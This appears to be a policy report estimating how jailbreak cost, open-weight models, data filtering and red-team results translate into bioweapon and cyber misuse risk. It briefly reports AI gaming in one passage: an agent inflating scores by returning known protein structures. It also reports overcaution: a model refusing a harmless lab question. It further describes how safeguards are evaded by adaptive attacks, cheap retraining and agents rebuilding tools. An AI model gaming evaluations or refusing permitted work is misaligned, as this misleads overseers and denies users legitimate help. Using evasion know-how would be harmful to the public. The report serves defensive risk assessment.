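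A commercial model may not stay a cheap route for long, because its developer can fix or withdraw it. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, defences already exist against every class of attack that worked in FAR.AI's test.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't read their requests, ban them or fix a weakness. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. The best-defended closed models take weeks. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models.

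Four hours of expert work at $100 an hour would cost $400. An attacker who hires the expert also avoids the developer's monitoring, which may be worth even more to them.

Running a large model privately requires expensive hardware. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But these figures are based on the prices of the developers' own online services, which could keep records and close accounts. Gleave says his team usually needs at least a few weeks to set up a new open model for retraining. He expects this to deter some attackers, though not well-resourced ones.

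Weak safeguards matter more as open models improve. For *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It multiplied each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests the model answered. After the researchers removed the safeguards, larger models scored much higher than smaller ones. The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure a model's knowledge better than its usefulness in a laboratory.

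### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so they may not offer equal help. AISI measured the gap in cybersecurity by finding which earlier closed models performed about as well as each open one. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

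CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. Neither result shows how far open models trail in biology. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

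Attackers can also wait for an open model of similar ability, which would take about half a year if the gap between open and closed models holds. Paying a $14,200 attack cost makes sense only if saving that time is worth as much to them. A ransomware gang that loses income every week might pay, but al-Qaeda, which pursued nuclear and biological weapons for most of a decade, could have waited.

### Filtering dangerous training data

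Developers can make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The model then never learns it, so an attacker who removes the model's refusals has less to gain.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from models' training data. The filtering cut the models' margin over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% while preserving useful abilities. If guessing scores 25%, for example, a model that would have scored 55% scores 45% instead.

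Attackers can try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that language models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. AISI, which took part in the research, says filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such retraining as defences that developers add later.

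Even multiplied by ten, however, the cost is still small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of those retraining runs needs about $50 of computing. Gleave expects recovery to take far more data, perhaps hundreds of billions of tokens. At the same price per token, training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens would cost about $16,000, but Gleave's token count is a guess, while the $50 estimate comes from an experiment.

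Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and for some of them, viral proteins were filtered out of the training data. As the models got larger, the filtered ones' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones' did, while their predictions for other proteins improved 99% as much. But most of the measured loss came from one family of viruses, so the filter may have had little effect on predictions for some others.

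Retraining on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. It took at most about $15 of computing for a model with 650 million parameters and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model would need roughly 500 billion to 900 billion parameters before recovery cost $14,200. This estimate extrapolates very far from small models, and falling computing prices would raise the required size.

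These costs exclude labour and the work of finding suitable data, though most of the suitable protein data is public. The tests measured how well models make predictions, so they can't show how much real danger the filter removed or the retraining restored. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (26 October 2026), a post about the experiment, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The results give that argument little support when the missing data is easy to obtain. They better support restricting access to the data, because the models generally needed sequences from a virus family to predict well for that family.

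### Specialised biological tools

A protein model may predict what a mutation does, but it can't teach an attacker to run a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general AI models may help people choose such tools, operate them and interpret the results. RAND likewise says that using the tools well takes deep expertise, which AI agents may partly replace. For a beginner, a specialised tool is therefore a poor substitute for a general model and may be useless without one, but a trained biologist could get much more from the tool.

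Some developers keep their biological tools private, but AI agents may be able to rebuild them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues gave four coding agents the training data for a tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access.

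All four agents matched a private molecule-design tool on the measure tested, the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. On ProteinMPNN, a public protein-design tool, Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 112.5% of the original's result, and the best attempt by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 97.7%. None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores on it by returning known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

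The test was easier than the task most attackers would face, because the researchers supplied the data. They also scored only selected functions, and some agents may have remembered published code, especially for ProteinMPNN. Still, withholding technical details offered little protection. Agents that saw only the ProteinMPNN abstract averaged 84.5% of the original's score, and those that saw the whole paper averaged 92.2%.

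Claude Fable 5 refused to take part, but the open-weight agents did not. An attacker might therefore rebuild a simple tool without breaking any well-defended model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering can't withstand agents that can retrain models, and that developers of powerful biological tools should verify their users. Identity checks should help with a tool as complex as RFdiffusion3, but they can't protect one that an agent can rebuild for $20. For simple tools, restricting the training data looks more promising.

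### Experts and published literature

Scientific papers are cheap and reading them attracts little attention, but they don't help as much as AI models do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments.

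*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared AI agents with biologists with PhDs. The best agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical steps, but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity. An expert can also do the laboratory work, but may refuse, demand a lot of money or call the police. For an attacker who trusts nobody, an open-weight model is probably a closer substitute for a closed model than an expert is.

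### What states can use instead

A state can also steal a model's weights, which would let it run the model without the developer's classifiers and account monitoring. On RAND's scale, a standard theft by a leading agency costs up to $10 million. Gleave estimates that training a comparable model from scratch would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Both routes cost far more than a few weeks of expert jailbreaking. A state would choose them for secrecy, unlimited use or independence from a foreign company, so raising the jailbreak's price by $10,000 or even $1 million would hardly affect the decision. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with a similar conclusion, that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but other governments mostly have to deter a state programme.

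### Whether hardening the best models still matters

Some researchers think that because attackers have so many alternatives, everyone is only as protected as the capable model with the weakest safeguards allows. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* takes this view of the models an attacker can access. Gleave predicts that if every American developer adopted the best current safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

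A small test gives this view some support. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a harmless question about preparing patient samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An expert gave 85% to the answers from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 75% to the answer from Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question with one grader can't establish that open models are generally as good, especially at the harder parts of building a weapon.

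Others argue that hardening the best models still matters because those models give help that weaker ones can't. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines a 2025 experiment in which beginners attempted laboratory work with AI advice. The mid-2025 models were often wrong, even about which materials and methods to use, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Such differences matter more in a long project, where errors compound.

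Attackers' behaviour also suggests that they value the best models. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, although it could have downloaded an open model. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who use its own services. Nobody knows how many have chosen open models, so a few such cases can't show what attackers generally prefer.

Hardening also gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Each new closed model moves the gap forward, so strong safeguards can keep protecting the newest abilities even as older ones spread.

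The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Four to seven months is long enough for a well-run company to fix many software flaws. Gleave has heard that some hospitals take more than a year to update their systems, so they would still be exposed. In biology, he expects AI to speed up vaccine development only modestly, because people still have to run trials, manufacture doses and deliver them. A six-month delay may prevent some attacks while it lasts, but it's unlikely to leave the world well protected afterwards.

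The case for hardening is therefore strongest where the newest models can do something that open ones can't. In cybersecurity, that advantage seems to last only months. In biology, correct advice could help a beginner a lot, but without a measurement of the gap between closed and open models, it's unclear how long a closed model would stay ahead.

### Whether to count only added risk

A developer could use these comparisons to count only the risk its model adds beyond the help attackers can already get elsewhere. This is reasonable because refusing a question that a free model answers well inconveniences honest biologists and stops few attackers.

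Every developer can excuse its own weakness by pointing to another's. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models that each cost $300 to break, and 100 attackers would each pay up to $5,000 for help. If one company raises its attack cost to $14,200, all 100 attackers use the other two models. If a second company does the same, they all use the third. The attackers give up only when the third company also raises its attack cost, assuming they have no other source. While its rivals remain weak, each company can truthfully say that its own weakness adds no risk, so all three may stay at $300. A shared minimum, such as FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard, is one way to avoid this.

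Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points over the best model already available, no single release looks very dangerous, but after ten releases the chance has risen by two percentage points. Developers could detect this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as an attacker who has the internet but no AI.

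A developer should treat an alternative source of help as reducing its own responsibility only if nobody can take that source away, as with a published paper or a model that many people have already downloaded. A jailbreak of a rival's model shouldn't count, because the rival may fix it next week. Even a permanent alternative excuses only the help it provides, so the developer of a stronger model remains responsible for the extra help its model gives. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason for caution, because whoever releases the most capable one makes that much help easy for every attacker to get and can't reverse the decision.

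## Turning attack cost into an estimate of risk

Red-teamers may find that getting past a model's safeguards takes two months. To judge whether that is enough, a developer also needs to know how many people would try to cause mass harm, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that if a developer can combine these figures to link a measurement of its safeguards to a level of risk, it can set a threshold and decide openly whether to release the model.

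The safety case by Clymer and colleagues contains a method for turning attack cost into an estimate of risk, called an uplift model. The method expresses attack cost as time and estimates how much harm an AI model adds each year by helping novices.

### How the uplift model works

The developer first estimates the risk if it doesn't release the AI model. Experts on the threat supply four inputs:

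- a, the number of attempts a year
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or dollars
- f(t), the distribution of how long people spend on an attempt
- p₀(t), the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds without the model

The yearly risk without the model is then:

**R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt**

The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of every length. With 10 attempts a year, an average chance of 1% and 1,000 deaths per success, the risk is 100 deaths a year. (The paper prints the with-model curve in this equation, but its definitions call for the no-model curve.)

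The developer then uses tests of the model's abilities to estimate p₁(t), the chance of success with the model's help and no safeguards.

Next, a red team measures how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Testers work through a set of harmful requests, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is E(r), the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers, including time added for bans. If an attacker would otherwise make Q requests a month, r requests would take r/Q months. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

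**p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)**

Suppose an attacker makes 50 requests a month, so 100 requests take two months. If evading the safeguards adds four months, the attacker needs six months to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after two.

The last step uses this slower curve, p₂, to calculate the risk with safeguards, and subtracts the risk without the model:

**R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt**

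**Added risk = R₂ − R₀**

Clymer and colleagues make the red team's task easier than a real attacker's, so that the test is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. Testers can start with the easiest requests, and they learn the score of every answer they submit. A novice attacker needs answers in an order that suits the project, and may lose weeks by acting on a wrong one.

### A worked example

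Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Twelve of them give up after one month, six after six months and two after 24 months, for a total of 96 months of work. Each month of work adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of success without the model, and 0.5 points with it.

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by the model |
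|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.048 | 48 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 0.48 | 480 | 432 |
| Two months of evasion for every month of useful work | 0.16 | 160 | 112 |
| A single two-month search for a jailbreak | 0.346 | 346 | 298 |

The first two results are 96 months multiplied by 0.05% and by 0.5%, which gives 0.048 and 0.48 successes. In the third case, an attacker needs three months to make one month's progress, so the number of successes falls to a third of 0.48, or 0.16.

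In the fourth case, the 12 people who last only one month can't finish the search. The equation would put their chance of success at zero, but they could work without the model, which adds 0.006 successes. The six-month attackers have four useful months left after the search and a 2% chance each, which adds 0.12. The two-year attackers have 22 useful months and an 11% chance each, which adds 0.22.

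### One-time and recurring costs

The statement that safeguards "cost attackers two months" could describe either of the last two cases, even though the recurring cost removes 74% of the risk that the model adds and the single search removes only 31%.

A one-time cost hardly slows patient attackers. The search uses up a third of a six-month attempt but only a twelfth of a two-year one. In the example, the two most patient people are a tenth of the attackers but account for 64% of the successes that remain after the search. A recurring cost, by contrast, takes two-thirds of everyone's time, however long they persist.

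A single search would have to take about 10.4 months to reduce the risk as much as the recurring cost does. Only the two-year attackers would finish it, with 13.6 useful months left. They would contribute 0.136 expected successes, and the other 18 people, working without the model, would contribute 0.024. A search of about three weeks, which is a plausible time for an expert to break one of today's best-defended models, would reduce expected successes only from 0.48 to about 0.41.

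These figures also assume that every search takes the same time, but E(r) is a distribution because some attackers are luckier or more skilled than others. If half of the attackers needed one month and the other half 19.8 months, the average would still be 10.4 months, but expected successes would rise from 0.16 to about 0.23. A developer that used only the average time would underestimate the risk.

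Developers can turn the one-time cost of finding a jailbreak into a recurring one by fixing jailbreaks soon after attackers start using them, but this only works for jailbreaks they notice. In the safety case, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. During testing, it also updates them whenever a tester has obtained three answers, because experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three in a day. Without these extra updates, a tester with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer in an afternoon, and the test would miss the benefit of daily fixes.

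When chances of success rise steadily, as they do here, a simple formula gives the recurring cost that would cancel the model's benefit:

**Months of evasion per month of useful work = speed-up from the model − 1**

The required attack cost depends heavily on how much the model speeds attackers up. If it made them ten times as fast, they would have to spend nine months on evasion for every month of useful work before the model stopped saving them time. If it made them only 1.4 times as fast, 12 days would be enough.

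### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their equations. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Fast attacks, and skilled groups that have already done most of the work |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | Attacks that more people try once a model makes them easier, or that many people start at once |
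| Attempts are independent | Groups, and strangers who share a jailbreak |
| The model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | Skilled groups that use it to cause more damage or do something they could never do alone |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | Skilled attackers who can work around a missing answer |
| Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more | Groups that divide the work, and harms for which a few answers provide most of the help |

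Most of these assumptions fail for skilled groups. Ten people who could divide a 10.4-month search perfectly would finish in about a month. A trained chemist whose request fails can look up part of the answer and ask the model a more innocent question about the rest, so the time testers spend on the original request overstates the time the chemist would need. Such attackers are a practical concern, since all five of Anthropic's biological cases involved scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

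Fast attacks are a problem even if a developer counts attempts shorter than two weeks. The ShinyHunters token thefts took about 34 hours, too little time for a daily update to help most of the victims.

Time is also a poor measure of how a model changes cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three effects: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and larger or better-defended victims. A gang that used a model to attack ten times as many companies might spend the same total time as before. The risk estimate therefore has to include the number of criminals and how many attacks each launches per year.

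For harms that need few requests, the red team's early results matter most. If each answer takes two days of evasion, 200 answers take 400 days, longer than nearly any novice would keep trying, but five answers take only ten days. A developer that assumed an attacker needed 200 answers when five were enough would greatly overstate the protection.

### How many people try

The most detailed public estimates of these inputs come from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers attacks by "lone wolves", whom he defines as individuals or groups of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only attacks with a virus that could start an epidemic. He estimates how many people could afford the equipment, and what share of them would spend at least a month on an attempt in a given year. Multiplying the two gives the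 number of attempts:

| Group | People | Attempts per million people a year | Attempts a year | Attempts a year with a very helpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | About 2.6 | About 5.2 |

The last column reflects Righetti's judgment that more people would try if they knew AI had made success much more likely. That judgment conflicts with the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. If Righetti is right, weak safeguards could raise the risk both by helping attackers and by encouraging more people to attack.

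The attempt rates are very uncertain. Righetti's ranges imply anywhere from less than one attempt a year to more than 60. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate is more than ten a year.

### How long they persist

Righetti estimates that of the people who spend one month on an attempt, 32% are still trying after three months, 16% after six, 8% after a year and 4% after two years. He drew on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and compared the results with how long people keep up diets and gym memberships.

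These shares can replace the invented ones in the worked example. If each person stops at the last of these points they reach, the average attempt lasts about three months. Twenty attempts then produce 0.31 expected successes without safeguards, 0.10 with the recurring cost and 0.18 with the single two-month search. The 8% of people who last a year or more account for 70% of the expected successes with the search.

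How much risk a single search removes depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. Righetti estimates that 2% to 30% of people would still be trying after a year. The two-month search removes about 67% of the added risk if all his persistence estimates are at the low end, but only about 23% if they are all at the high end. The recurring cost removes 74% in both cases because it slows everyone by the same factor. This is a strong reason to prefer recurring costs when nobody knows how persistent attackers are.

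### How likely they are to succeed

Righetti reports a survey that asked experts and forecasters how likely a science graduate would be to make an influenza virus in a working laboratory without AI. The median answers were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after 12. The chance rises unevenly, more than quadrupling between the third and sixth months. Combined with the survey's estimates of how long people would persist, these figures imply that 63% of successes would come from people who work for at least a year. Patient attackers may therefore matter even more than they do in the worked example.

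*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble making a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

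So few people finished that this difference could easily be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

In the worked example, the model made success ten times as likely and added 0.432 expected successes a year before safeguards. If it made success 1.4 times as likely, it would add about 0.02 a year, and at 2.62 times, about 0.08. At 0.74 times, attackers would do better without the model, so it would add nothing. Having to spend two months on evasion for every month of useful work would cancel any benefit in this range.

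AI models appear to help much more in tests done on computers than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. A developer that treated this as a 3.4-fold speed-up would conclude that its safeguards needed to impose 2.4 months of evasion per month of useful work, six times what the laboratory trial's central estimate implies. Knowing the right answer is only part of laboratory work, so the trial is the better guide to how much the models it tested help.

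But those models are now more than a year old, and the 2026 model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested gave better advice. So the with-model curve has probably risen, though measuring the rise would require another laboratory trial.

The no-model curve is also in dispute. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of the people without AI grew human cells, but few completed the whole sequence. If novices are more capable than most experts think, the total risk is higher, but less of it comes from AI.

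### What experts expect overall

Experts can also estimate the total risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

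The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also covers safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their best models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 89% of the increase in risk. The 0.4% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from jailbreak protection, and the experts didn't say how high an attack cost they had in mind.

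For a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

The same forecasters put the yearly risk of a major outbreak caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%. After they saw the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. They also considered what they would think if a later trial had better results for AI:

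| Source | Condition | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Baseline | 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches top virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | After the 2025 trial | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Parry and colleagues | A later trial finds 50% success with AI | 1.3% |
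| Righetti | Lone-wolf epidemic, baseline | 0.15% |
| Righetti | AI gives strong help with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% |

The estimates cover different events. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by lone wolves, but includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. Even so, in every source, the risk with very helpful AI is roughly two to seven times its starting level.

A fivefold increase in novices' success raised the forecasters' estimate of total risk only about twofold. This is consistent with the uplift model, in which only the risk from novices would rise fivefold. If novices caused a third of the original 0.3% risk, and accidents and skilled attackers caused the rest, the risk from novices would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, bringing the total to 0.7%.

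Experts have expected too much from AI in the laboratory and too little on written tests. Most experts in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match top virologists on a written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey's figures then implied a risk of 1.5%, yet the later panel still estimated 0.3%. The two panels differed, but the gap suggests that people are poor at predicting what they will conclude from a test result.

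### How far the answer moves

Righetti estimates that his lone-wolf scenario causes an average of 2,000 deaths a year without further help from AI, and 14,000 if AI gives strong help with laboratory work and planning and developers add no safeguards. His 90% ranges run from 146 to 35,000 deaths and from 1,200 to 305,000. Four of the inputs show why the ranges are so wide:

| Input | Central estimate | Range | High end divided by low end |
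|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2.6 | 0.7 to 66 | 100 |
| Chance that a science graduate could make the virus without AI | 1% | 0.1% to 4% | 40 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 |

Multiplying the values in the last column together gives a range of 1.6 million to one. Righetti's range for deaths without AI is much narrower, about 240 to one. He draws random values for every input many times, and the inputs are rarely all high or all low together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also recommends this technique, called Monte Carlo simulation.

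The simulated range may still be too narrow if the inputs rise together. A model that makes an attack easier may well make it more tempting too, which would raise both the success rate and the attempt rate. Righetti found that expected deaths were less than 10,000 a year when graduates' laboratory success rate was raised to 10%, less than 33,000 when their attempt rate was raised to one per million, and more than 100,000 when both were raised.

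Righetti's headline figures are also medians of very skewed distributions. Clymer and colleagues set their risk threshold in terms of expected harm, which is a mean, and a few terrible outcomes pull the mean far above the median. If Righetti's results are roughly lognormal, a median of 14,000 deaths corresponds to a mean of nearly 60,000. A developer that compared the median with its threshold could approve a model whose expected harm was four times as high as it thought.

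Eleven reviewers who gave their own estimates reached similar results, with a median increase from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. They had read Righetti's reasoning and figures first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The six subject experts among them expected a much smaller increase, from 5,000 to 7,000.

Some of this uncertainty doesn't matter when a developer compares safeguards by the share of added risk they remove. Risk with and without safeguards is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage per success, so if safeguards change neither, both cancel out of that share. In the worked example, the recurring cost removes 74% of the added risk whether there are two attempts a year or 200.

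But the number of remaining deaths depends on every input. If safeguards cut Righetti's central estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year by 74%, about 3,000 would remain. Near the top of his range, the same reduction would leave about 70,000. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that one safeguard is better than another without knowing whether either is good enough.

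## Raising the cost or aiming for near-zero attack success

A developer can try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, or try to stop nearly every attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues favour the first goal and argue that making attacks expensive could protect a model as effectively as making them fail more often.

The argument for aiming for near-zero attack success is that if one attack could kill a million people, even an attack cost that deters nearly everyone may leave too much risk.

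### How a success rate becomes a price

The two goals are closely linked, because lowering the success rate makes an attacker pay for more tries. If every try has the same chance of success, the average cost of the first success is approximately:

**Expected cost = (cost per try + penalty per failure) ÷ success rate**

The penalty is anything a failed try costs beyond the fee, such as replacing a banned account. (The formula counts one penalty too many, since the last try succeeds, but this hardly matters when successes are rare.)

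If each try costs an attacker $0.50 and 0.1% of tries succeed, the first success costs $500 on average. Cutting the success rate to 0.001% raises that to $50,000. A developer that can't lower the success rate can still raise the average cost 41-fold, to about $20,500, by making each failure cost the attacker another $20.

But attackers who are lucky pay much less than the average. The last column below shows how often someone with $5,000 would succeed before running out of money:

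| Success rate per try | Penalty per failure | Average cost of first success | Chance of success with $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | $500 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | $20 | $20,500 | 22% |
| 0.001% | None | $50,000 | 10% |
| 0.001% | $20 | About $2 million | 0.2% |

If a successful attack costs $50,000 on average and ten people with $5,000 each tried every year, about one a year would succeed, even though the average cost is ten times their budget. To stop nearly all of them, a developer has to push the average cost hundreds of times above their budget, which is much the same as aiming for near-zero attack success.

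### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula overstates an attacker's expected cost when the attacker learns from failed tries. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.001% chance of success per try, and learning doubles that chance after every 1,000 tries. The attacker would need about 5,800 tries on average instead of 100,000, so at $0.50 a try the expected cost falls from $50,000 to about $2,900.

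*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, shows how much attackers can gain by adapting. It tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but tailored attacks against them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

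This is strong evidence against trusting a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test. It is much weaker evidence about attack cost, because Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also tested each defence in isolation, whereas the best-defended commercial models combine several defences, and their developers also ban accounts.

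Nasr and colleagues accept computing cost as protection when it is comparable to the cost of breaking a modern cipher, but not when a cluster of graphics processors could break the defence in 24 hours. Renting 100 processors for a day at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $4,800, which many novices could pay.

### How rare success would have to be

The largest tolerable success rate depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does. Suppose ten determined people a year try to get a model's help with a catastrophic attack, and a society will tolerate one success in 10,000 years. The success rate can then be at most one in 100,000 attempts.

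The size of the harm determines how strict this has to be. If each success killed a million people, one in 10,000 years would mean 100 deaths a year on average. The table shows what the same average would allow for smaller attacks, still with ten attempts a year:

| Deaths per success | Tolerable frequency | Highest tolerable chance per attempt | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
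| 1,000 | Once in 10 years | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 100,000 | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 million | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/n if all n trials fail. A trial is one person's whole attempt, which may take weeks, rather than a single query. If each trial took 40 hours at $100 an hour, 300,000 trials would cost $1.2 billion.

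Existing tests are far smaller than this. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty test, none of about 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per person. At that upper limit, ten attempts a year would produce about one success every six years.

However, most people who get a model's help will still fail to make a weapon, so safeguards don't have to meet a standard alone. If only one in 100 of these people would succeed, the safeguards could fail once in 1,000 attempts and still meet the strictest standard in the table. Showing that failure rate would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is expensive but conceivable.

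Even 300,000 trials without a successful attack would not be conclusive, because real attackers look for the weakest point, build on each other's work and share what they find, rather than trying attacks at random. If one person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else's chance of success may jump from almost zero to almost one until the developer fixes it. Each new version of the model or its safeguards also makes the old trials weaker evidence.

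A developer that wants near-zero success therefore has to argue partly from how its system works. Three layers of defence that each miss one dangerous attempt in 50 would together miss one in 125,000 if they fail independently. But if one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three for the same reason, the combined miss rate is at least one in 1,000. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on requests and answers, so that one can catch what another misses. Gleave warns that some popular monitoring tools undermine this independence because they rely on the model's internal signals and may fail when the model does.

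### Why Gleave changed his mind

Gleave has studied attacks on AI systems for a decade, and for much of that time he argued that attackers had the lasting advantage. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that, "with the right technologies", defenders now seem to have that advantage against someone who wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation.

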